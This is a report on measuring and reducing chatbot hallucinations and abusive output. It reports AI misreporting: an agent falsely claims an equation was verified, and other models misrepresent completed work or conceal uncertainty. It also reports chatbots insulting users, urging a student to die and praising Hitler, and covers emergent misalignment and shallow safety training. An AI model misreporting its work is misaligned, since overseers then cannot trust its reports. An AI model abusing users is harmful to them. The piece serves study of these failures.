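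A well-calibrated model also can't necessarily tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the AUC of the model's stated confidence was 0.69, up from 0.50 with ordinary training. This means a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one only about 70% of the time. Stated confidence is a useful signal, but filtering answers by it would discard many correct ones.

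In a second experiment, on mathematics, the reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues improved calibration further by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty. But that version's accuracy fell significantly on other subjects, perhaps because the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned.

The reward doesn't train a model to abstain. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model reports that 10% confidence, and "I don't know" scores at most 0, so guessing still scores slightly higher. The company running the chatbot would have to show the confidence to users or hide answers below some threshold. An advantage of applying the threshold outside the model is that it doesn't rely on the model to follow it. Moon found that small models mostly ignored thresholds stated in the prompt.

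Other researchers have trained models to abstain by giving partial credit for "I don't know", as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. This builds a single level of caution into the model's weights. A stated probability is more flexible, because a doctor and a quiz player can use the same model with different thresholds, but the user or the company must then decide when to accept an answer.

The simplest approach is to tell the chatbot to flag uncertainty. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) cites a study by the marketing agency First Page Sage, which found that this single instruction reduced hallucinations by 26.9% and that web retrieval with extended reasoning brought the rate down to 8.6%. These figures are weak evidence because Blake doesn't explain how the agency chose its questions or defined a hallucination.

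### Training models to disclose their failures

When an agent skips a step or reports a test it never ran, the user needs an honest account of what happened more than a confidence score. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a training method for this called confessions. After the model gives its main answer, it is asked for a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader rewards the report only for honesty, and this reward doesn't change the main answer's score, so admitting that it guessed or cheated doesn't lower the model's reward.

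The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it on tasks that included hallucination. When the main answer was false or left out a shortcoming, the model's report often disclosed this, and the training made the reports modestly more honest. A company can use a confession as a reason to reject the answer or warn the user, though the confession doesn't correct the answer. Confessions also can't reveal errors that the model has no sign of. If it has learned a false association, for example, it will probably report that its answer was fine.

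An incident at OpenAI shows why a routine request for such a report could be useful. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol that updated an internal research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the company's monitoring system, the model's reasoning showed that it knew this was false. The agent checked the claim only after someone challenged it, and then reported that the script had copied in the expected result.

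OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work or conceal uncertainty from ChatGPT users. It replaced the last reply in past conversations with one from the new model, then used another model to label the results. Compared with GPT-5.5, misrepresentation of completed work fell by about 30% and concealed uncertainty by 10%. The system card doesn't attribute these changes to any particular training method. OpenAI compared many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a change as small as 10% could be due to chance.

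Later models do not always improve on earlier ones, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles.

### What did GPT-6.1 Terra's error rate measure?

One of the largest reductions reported in 2026 is for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model for routine office work. According to Blake, it had a factual error rate of 16.7% in OpenAI's internal tests when set to reason only briefly, down from 53.6%, a drop of about 69%. The 53.6% is presumably for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises a "significant step up on factuality" over that model. The new model also costs half as much to use.

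Blake doesn't name the test. It is most likely the one on user-flagged cases, the only hallucination test listed in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built this test from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new model's replies contained any factual error and how often they repeated the specific error the user had reported.

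If Terra's figures come from the first of these measures, about one reply in six contained at least one factual error. The share of claims that were false may be different, since a reply can contain many claims. OpenAI chose the conversations for being prone to hallucination, so in that case the error rate on typical requests should be lower than 16.7%, which Blake treats as the lowest rate that companies should expect in practice. If the figures come from another benchmark, readers need to know its questions and its denominator to interpret them.

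The two measures can show different amounts of improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but it made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. It avoided many of the old mistakes but made new ones in the same conversations.

Companies' own figures can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. The reported reduction between the two models therefore grew from about 66% to 79%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would represent its best estimate of the models' performance. The improvement looks large in either version, but a difference of a few points between two companies' models could easily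 be smaller than a revision like this.

### The cost of withholding answers

Semantic entropy, probes and stated confidence all produce a score, and the simplest way to use it is to withhold every answer that looks too doubtful. Suppose a chatbot generates 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and a detector withholds 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. This removes 240 wrong answers and 70 right ones, leaving 690 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The error rate users see falls from 30% to about 9%.

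The chatbot gives up 70 correct answers to avoid 240 wrong ones, so withholding is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 29% as much harm as a right answer does good. Most people would accept that trade. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5's consistency check had a similar effect, removing about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions.

The same detector is much less attractive on a better model. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

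| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld | Errors among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no detector | 700 | 300 | 0 | 30% |
| Weaker model with detector | 630 | 60 | 310 | 8.7% |
| Better model, no detector | 950 | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| Better model with detector | 855 | 10 | 135 | 1.2% |

The error rate still falls by more than three quarters, but the chatbot now withholds 95 correct answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may hold for drug doses, but people who ask for film trivia would probably find such a chatbot annoying. As models improve, detectors therefore have to raise fewer false alarms to remain worth using.

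The example also shows a better tradeoff than some real results. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to make a model decline doubtful questions, it made meaningfully fewer errors but gave only about half as many correct answers.

Instead of withholding a doubtful answer, a chatbot could show it with a warning, search for a source, or pass the question to a slower and more expensive model. These options preserve some of the 70 correct answers, but they work only if users heed the warning or the second attempt is better than the first.

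### What human checking adds

A person can catch errors that no signal inside the model reveals. Someone who looks up the capital of Australia will find that it's Canberra, even if the model answered Sydney ten times in a row. People can also notice that a source exists but doesn't support the claim, or that a summary is accurate but irrelevant.

The two students who checked *HalluHard* replies needed about five minutes per claim. Law360 reports that LexisNexis defended its tool partly by pointing out that users can follow its links and review the sources. That is an advantage over a chatbot without links, but a lawyer who doesn't follow them is relying on the model alone, and following every link uses up some of the time the tool saved.

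Human checkers also make mistakes, and even the two students sometimes disagreed about whether a source supported a claim. A checker who has seen fifty correct answers in a row may also stop looking closely, and this risk grows as errors become rarer.

Having a person check only the answers that a detector withholds reduces the work. In the example with 300 errors, checking the 310 withheld answers at five minutes each would take about 26 hours. If the person then restores the 70 right answers and corrects the 240 wrong ones, users get all 1,000 answers, and only 60 (6%) are wrong.

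Finding the last 60 errors would mean checking the 690 answers the detector passed, which would take about 57 more hours. Each error would take nearly an hour to find, compared with about six minutes among the answers the detector flagged. An hour is well worth spending to catch an invented quotation in a report to a government, but few people would spend it to catch a wrong date in a pub quiz.

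## How often do chatbots abuse their users, and in what circumstances?

Abusive output is far too rare for researchers to calculate rates and compare models as they do with hallucinations, which turn up hundreds of times in a test of a few thousand questions. Most of the evidence comes from individual conversations that users posted online and companies later confirmed. These cases show what abuse chatbots can produce and what sometimes leads up to it, but they give only a rough idea of how often it happens.

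### Yuanbao

Tencent launched Yuanbao in May 2024 and later built it into its messaging app WeChat, where tens of millions of people use it each day. According to The Star's *It’s HAL out there*, no one had reported it insulting anyone before January 2026. That month, a user with the handle Jianghan posted on the social network RedNote about using Yuanbao to debug and change code. It called one request "dumb", asked "Can't you debug it yourself?" and told the user to get lost. Jianghan counted two outbursts within two hours, and posted screenshots and a screen recording. Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, translates one reply as calling the user annoying and adding "you simply waste other people's time every day".

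Tencent apologized the next day and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". Some people online suspected that an irritated employee had typed the replies, but the company said it found no sign of this in its logs. It promised to investigate and, according to TechNode, to make technical upgrades to prevent a repeat. TechNode reported that several users had shared such replies, while The Star described only one, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

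About six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image. After he requested several changes, it produced an image with an obscenity about the reader's mother in place of the greeting. Tencent apologized again. According to TechNode, the company attributed the image to abnormal output in a conversation with several exchanges and said it had acted immediately to correct the problem. The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists the harm as psychological and as a violation of the man's rights.

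The January repair therefore didn't prevent all insults. It may have made them rarer, but one well-known case before it and one after it are too few to compare. It may also have covered only replies about code, but Tencent's description was too general to show whether it did.

Bad luck alone doesn't easily explain two insults to one person in two hours. It is a possible explanation, and the one "low-probability anomaly" suggests, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. But if each reply independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being abusive, someone who received 100 more replies after an insult would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of another. There would then be roughly 10,000 people insulted once for every person insulted twice in a session, and some of them would probably have complained publicly in the year and a half before. Something about this user's conversation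 probably raised the odds. The first insult may have done so if the user carried on in the same conversation, because the model's input includes its own earlier replies.

### Gemini and Bing

In November 2024, Google's Gemini called a graduate student in Michigan "a waste of time and resources" and asked the student to die. The student was working through homework questions about the difficulties older adults face, and had just pasted in a true-or-false question about children who live with their grandparents. Some of the homework dealt with subjects such as elder abuse, but nothing in it invited an insult. Google told CBS News that the reply was nonsensical and broke its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones, but it didn't give a cause.

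Microsoft's Bing chatbot became abusive within days of its launch in February 2023. In one case, a user asked where a new *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the film wasn't out yet. When the user corrected this hallucination, the chatbot called the user "wrong, confused, and rude".

The most famous Bing conversation lasted about two hours. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose had not asked for advice about his marriage, but he had deliberately moved the conversation away from web searches by asking about the hidden side of the chatbot's personality, so this was not ordinary use.

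Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. On 17 February 2023, the company limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. Microsoft said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a cap could prevent the longest conversations without affecting most users. Short conversations could also go wrong, as the *Avatar* dispute shows. The company began to relax the limits a few days after imposing them.

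### When a company changes the instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. Some users were goading it and wanted part of this offensive material, but the people it insulted had not asked for it, and some had never addressed Grok.

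xAI deleted posts and apologized four days later. It blamed a change to the instructions that Grok received along with users' posts, which had been active for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When that post was hateful, Grok's reply tended to be hateful too. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines through experiments and removed them, and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

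A company can test an explanation like this by restoring the old instructions and seeing whether the abuse returns, and it can fix the problem quickly by deleting a few lines. Neither Tencent nor Google reported a change of instructions before Yuanbao and Gemini insulted users. A company has much less evidence for diagnosing or fixing the problem when a model insults one person among millions who use it under the same instructions.

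The two situations also need separate rates. New instructions can raise the chance of abuse in every conversation at once, so many people notice within hours. A yearly average would depend mostly on whether it included the 16 hours when the instructions were active, and would be a poor guide to what a user should expect on any other day.

### Swearing without abuse

In August 2026, many people noticed that ChatGPT had started to swear. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a chat about the television series *Jujutsu Kaisen* in which ChatGPT used the f-word to stress how badly a character had behaved. The writer, Graham Barlow, had typed "God damn" but nothing stronger. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* relays other examples from Business Insider, including an expletive describing a quantity of sliced green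 onions in a recipe and another in a conversation about an outage at GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

This profanity isn't abuse, because ChatGPT aimed it at a fictional character, a vegetable and a website. Barlow thought it improved the conversation, and an Australian told Business Insider that it made ChatGPT sound more natural. Another user found it a bit excessive at first. Unwanted swearing is still a fault, because the chatbot has misjudged the tone that a person wants.

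The cause is unclear. The swearing began at about the time OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for free ChatGPT users, and OpenAI declined to comment. Barlow points to the company's published guidelines, under which its models should not swear by default but may when the context calls for it, for example when a user asks them to talk like a realistic pirate. Several users thought ChatGPT was copying their style. Microsoft had given a similar explanation for some of Bing's replies, and Grok had been explicitly instructed to imitate.

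Counting swear words doesn't measure abuse, though it is easy to do. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports on a study by the AI testing firm Vals, which searched the transcripts of 102 models for the f-word and a few milder outbursts. Vals found none in the transcripts of 88 models. At the other extreme, MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore in more than 8% of its transcripts.

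Almost all of the swearing was in the reasoning that models write before they answer, which users seldom see. Models usually swore when they were struggling with the task, and they succeeded in only 12% of the runs in which they swore, compared with 39% of all runs. TechSpot mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude swore as it gave up on a broken coding challenge. None of this swearing was directed at a user, so MiMo's 8% does not measure how often it abuses users. The 88 models with clean transcripts may still be abusive, because the search would have missed abuse that contains no swear words, such as Gemini's message to the student.

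### What system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's ChatGPT update, includes a score for hate, which is the share of test conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Luna 96.5%. If these models broke the policy in 2% to 4% of ordinary conversations, millions of people would have seen it happen.

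OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It chose difficult examples from real use that its existing models weren't yet handling well, and it tested the models without the safeguards used in ChatGPT.

The set may also be small. As few as 57 conversations could produce these exact scores, with one failure for Sol and two for Luna. The previous default model scored 100% in its May version and 96.5% in its June version, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the June version and either new model. With so few failures, a change of two or three percentage points is weak evidence that a model has improved or worsened.

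A larger set would not solve the main problem, which is that these tests mostly measure how models respond to harmful requests. A model fails by writing hateful text when asked, which is not abusive output. None of the eight categories in the August card covers harassment. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 included a score for threatening harassment, but it came from the same kind of test.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, uses the same approach. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests, except for a statistically insignificant drop on hateful images. The card's closest measure of rudeness is a test of harmless requests, in which Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse or to add needlessly judgmental warnings. Anthropic likewise tested how its model Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, in single messages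 and in longer conversations. These tests don't measure how often a chatbot insults users who haven't asked it to.

### Why small tests miss rare abuse

A developer could try to measure unprovoked abuse directly by sending the model ordinary requests and counting the insults. If each reply has a probability $q$ of being abusive, the chance of seeing at least one abusive reply in $n$ tests is

$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

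Suppose the probability $q$ that a reply is abusive is one in a million. A developer who tests 10,000 replies has about a 1% chance of finding an abusive one. But a chatbot with 20 million daily users who each receive five replies would produce 100 million replies a day, of which about 100 would be abusive. The developer could therefore test the model carefully and still see screenshots of abusive replies the day after release.

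The developer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one abusive reply. If 10,000 tests produce no abusive replies, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about 30,000 abusive replies in 100 million.

A few days before the first Yuanbao insult, China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for chatbots. According to Li, the rules would require companies to ensure that their models do not generate content that insults or defames others. No practical amount of testing could show that a model never does so.

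Public complaints cover far more conversations than any test, but they have the same weakness as the count of court decisions about invented cases: nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. Suppose Yuanbao writes 100 million replies a day. It would have written about 4.5 billion over the 45 days or so that include both of its well-known cases, which makes one reported insult for every 2.25 billion replies. If one insult in a thousand reaches the news, the real rate is about one in 2.25 million replies. If one in ten does, the rate is about one in 225 million, and the available evidence fits either figure.

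An average abuse rate of one in a million could mean that every request carries the same tiny risk, or that one request in a million nearly always produces abuse. In the second case, a developer will learn nothing new by repeating the same 10,000 requests. Testing more kinds of request would help, especially long conversations in which the user keeps asking for changes.

Another approach is to search for failures on purpose. *WeirdChat*, a public catalog from the AI research organization Transluce, contains more than 175,000 transcripts in which automated methods drew unexpected behavior from leading models with public weights. It covers over 1,300 patterns, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. Transluce notes that as models improve, such behavior often comes to light only after widespread use. A search like this can reveal a problem before users encounter it, but can't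 be used to estimate how often they would, because the methods look for requests that make models misbehave.

### Forecasting from small tests

Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, presents a method for estimating risks that are too rare to appear in a test. For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ that the model would respond with the unwanted behavior. They can sometimes measure $p$ even when it is tiny. If the behavior is one specific sentence, they can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in it, without having the model generate the sentence.

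Most prompts will have a negligible $p$, so the forecast relies on the riskiest ones. A larger set of prompts will usually include a worse one than any in the test, and the method estimates how much worse. It first converts each probability into a score,

$$s = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If the researchers plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $s$ against $s$ itself, the upper end should be close to a straight line. They fit the line to the top scores in the test and extend it to the share $1/n$, which gives the score they expect from the worst of $n$ prompts.

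The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 test prompts has a one-in-$10^{10}$ chance of producing an insult, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-$10^{8}$ chance. The exponent has fallen by a fifth, from 10 to 8, and the method assumes that it will keep falling by a fifth with each further tenfold increase.

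| Number of prompts | Chance of an insult from the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 130,000 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 12,500 | forecast |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,900 | forecast |

In this invented example, at least one of ten million prompts is forecast to be tens of thousands of times riskier than any of the 1,000 test prompts. A developer who looked only at the test prompts would see no cause for concern. The forecast is for the worst prompt, not the average one, so it doesn't directly give the number of insults per day.

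Jones and colleagues found that forecasts of this kind could predict behavior across up to a thousand times more prompts than they had tested. The behaviors included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. Forecasting insults is difficult because they can take so many forms. A developer can easily calculate the probability of the exact words "get lost", but this is only a lower limit on the probability of an insult. To cover other wordings, the developer would have to generate many replies to each prompt and have a grader check them, and rare insults might not appear among those replies.

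The forecast also holds only if the test prompts resemble what users will send. A developer who tested only single questions would have had little warning of what Bing did in long conversations. The probabilities apply only to one model with one set of instructions. A forecast for Grok from early July 2025 would no longer have applied once xAI changed the instructions.

### Harm from friendly replies

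Some of the most serious complaints about chatbots concern replies that may not be insulting. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Other families, users and US state attorneys general have brought similar suits, some alleging that the chatbot fed a user's delusions. In its August 2026 system card, OpenAI lists safeguards for teenagers, such as tools for parents and encouragement to take breaks from long sessions.

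When a chatbot agrees with someone's delusion, its reply may be warm, encouraging and welcome. Such a reply isn't abusive, but it can do much more damage than a rude dismissal. It is also harder to spot from a single screenshot, because the harm may build up over weeks of agreeable messages. Gemini's message to the student belongs to both classes, because it demeaned the student and urged them to die.

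OpenAI publishes more about this wider class of harm than about insults. For its August 2026 update, it tested models in long conversations with realistic but deliberately difficult simulated users, and measured the share of the model's messages that followed its policies. In conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the June version of the previous default model. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the new model in live use. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two results differed.

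## Why does preference training leave abusive language possible?

People who compare two replies to a polite question rarely pick the one that insults the user, so preference training should make insults less likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early test of this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave InstructGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 the openings of passages, some harmless and some very toxic, and used an automatic detector to score what the models wrote next. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for a respectful continuation. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

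Toxic text on request isn't abusive output, but the result shows that InstructGPT could still write such text, and that its training had mostly made it better at following the prompt. Human raters confirmed the results for the respectful and plain prompts. They rated a version with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training as the least toxic, but they also liked its continuations least, perhaps because many were very short or broken.

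### What the training objective allows

Preference training rewards high-scoring replies but limits how far the model may move from its starting point, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. For a conversation $x$ and a reply $y$, the usual objective is to find the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

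Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their training method:

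$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

In the best model, each reply's probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, a reply that was possible before training remains possible, however low its score.

Suppose an abusive reply starts with a probability of one in a thousand and scores 10 points below the alternatives, which all score the same. With $\beta=1$, and ignoring the rescaling, its probability falls to $0.001\times e^{-10}$, or about 45 in a billion. But if the reward model is inaccurate on an unusual conversation and scores the abusive reply only 2 points below the others, its probability stays above one in ten thousand. The table shows how the result depends on the score gap and $\beta$.

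| Score gap | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 in a trillion | 45 in a billion | 7 in a million |
| 5 points | 45 in a billion | 7 in a million | 82 in a million |
| 2 points | 18 in a million | 135 in a million | 368 in a million |

A 2-point reward gap between a polite reply and an insult is plausible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to an 88% probability that people prefer the polite reply, and a 10-point gap corresponds to 99.995%. Only an infinite gap, which would mean that nobody ever chose the insult, would reduce the insult's probability to zero.

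With $\beta=1$, the insult is about 3,000 times as likely in the misjudged conversation as in an ordinary one. If the reward model misjudged one conversation in 3,000, those conversations would produce about half of all the insults. Halving the remaining risk in ordinary conversations would then reduce the total by only about a quarter.

Reward models can easily make such mistakes because they learn from a limited set of comparisons. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on about 33,000 prompts, only 8.4% of which were chat. Later developers have surely used more, but no set of comparisons can include everything that people paste into a chatbot.

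### Why developers keep the penalty

Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, abusive replies could in theory disappear. But *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best model would then put all its probability on whichever text scored highest, and lose the variety it had learned. Rafailov and colleagues give another reason for the penalty. The reward model's scores are accurate only for text like its training data, so a model that moves too far from the starting model can earn high scores for bad replies.

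Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as updating a belief. The starting model is the initial belief about what text to write, and the reward is evidence about which text people want. Evidence of finite strength can make a possibility very unlikely but can't rule it out.

They also describe a target that rules some texts out. If a chatbot must never curse, the developer can multiply the old probability of each text by 0 if it contains a curse and by 1 if it doesn't, then rescale. (The paper has the 0 and 1 reversed.) Texts with curses then have zero probability, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. In principle, this works for a list of forbidden words. To rule out abuse, the developer would need a rule that recognizes every demeaning reply, including those without a rude word, such as Gemini's message to the student in Michigan. The developer would also have to train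 a network to match the target, and the network may not match it exactly.

The software that runs a model can discard the least likely tokens before choosing each one, which makes some replies impossible. But a reply can be unlikely without containing any unlikely tokens. If the abusive reply with a probability of 45 in a billion is ten tokens long, its tokens have a typical probability of about 18% each, which is high enough to pass most cutoffs.

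Real training also doesn't reach the exact solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The reward model can also score only the replies that the chatbot writes during training. If it wrote one reply to each of the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for this stage of InstructGPT, an insult with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about 31 times. One with a probability of one in a million would have only a 3% chance of appearing at all, so training would rarely penalize it directly. Penalizing one insult probably makes similar ones less likely too. The formula helps explain why some risk remains, but it is a poor way to calculate that risk because the true probabilities could be higher or lower than it predicts.

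### Toxic components that remain

The pattern that the formula describes in a model's output also appears in at least one model's weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model by today's standards. They trained a probe on more than 560,000 online comments to recognize toxic language, then searched the model for components whose effect pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these components promoted swear words, and others promoted contemptuous words such as "idiots", "whining" and "smug".

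The researchers then applied direct preference optimization, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic components remained, almost unchanged, as did the rest of the model. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the hidden states so that they triggered the toxic components less often.

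To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic components easier to trigger. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before preference training, and the model still predicted ordinary text equally well.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the weights moved so little because training penalized the model for diverging from its starting point. That is plausible, since many small changes can earn the reward with little penalty while keeping everything else the model has learned. But they didn't test this by training a model without the penalty. They also used GPT-2 medium, which isn't a chatbot, and trained it on only a few thousand preference pairs, far less post-training than a modern model goes through. The experiment shows that preference training can work by avoidance, but not that it always does.

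### Training that fades after the first few words

Preference training may also change the start of a reply more than the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. The Llama chat model began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When the chat and base models were given a harmful answer and predicted each next token, their predictions differed strongly for the first few tokens and much less for later ones.

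The first few words of a reply also strongly affected whether it was harmful. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with a short refusal, such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. A base model will usually continue a refusal that has already been started, so a developer can make it look safe just by training it to begin replies that way.

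Qi and colleagues trace this to the examples that models learn from. People who write model replies for supervised fine-tuning don't start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized for it, so it learns little about how to recover once it has started one.

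Something similar could happen with insults. If a chatbot's training has mostly taught it to open politely, an unlucky first few words could make its later predictions resemble those of the base model, which was trained on many quarrels. This is an extrapolation, because Qi and colleagues tested harmful requests rather than polite ones that received rude answers.

The weakness isn't inherent to preference training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text much more strongly throughout the reply than standard direct preference optimization did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method.

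### How narrow training can produce broad hostility

Post-training can also introduce hostility the developer did not intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, all answered with insecure code and no warning. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment (Dubiński, Betley et al., *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

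At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

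Most of these answers are malicious advice rather than insults, but they suggest that a model can learn general hostility from examples that contain none. To find out how, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly influenced misaligned answers.

The most influential feature, named the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Boosting it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them less malicious. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. Another responds to scathing reviews and promotes words like "pathetic" and "lousy".

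Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, because predicting a villain's next line requires some representation of villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards whatever makes bad advice more likely. Strengthening a malicious character does this, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four models with public weights. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with the features responsible, and stories about villains and domination kept recurring.

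An example closer to the documented cases of abuse comes from OpenAI, which trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, leaving out the examples that teach refusal. Wang and colleagues found that this model sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. OpenAI hadn't trained it to do this, and the researchers think this was probably a side effect of training it to be helpful at all costs. Further fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made the problem worse.

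### Is there an evil character inside the model?

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, apply a similar idea to chosen traits, including malice, flattery and hallucination. To get the vector for malice, researchers record a model's hidden states while its system prompt tells it to be evil, record them again while the prompt tells it to be kind, and subtract the averages:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{evil}}-\bar h_{\text{kind}}.$$

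A reply whose hidden states lie further along $v$ should be more malicious, and adding $v$ to the hidden states should make the model more malicious. The Anthropic researchers found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors, which could explain emergent misalignment.

There is more reason to be cautious about the hallucination vector. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which extracts vectors of this kind, defines the trait as inventing details to seem more knowledgeable. That definition may capture a model's readiness to guess, but a model that has learned a false association can hallucinate without guessing.

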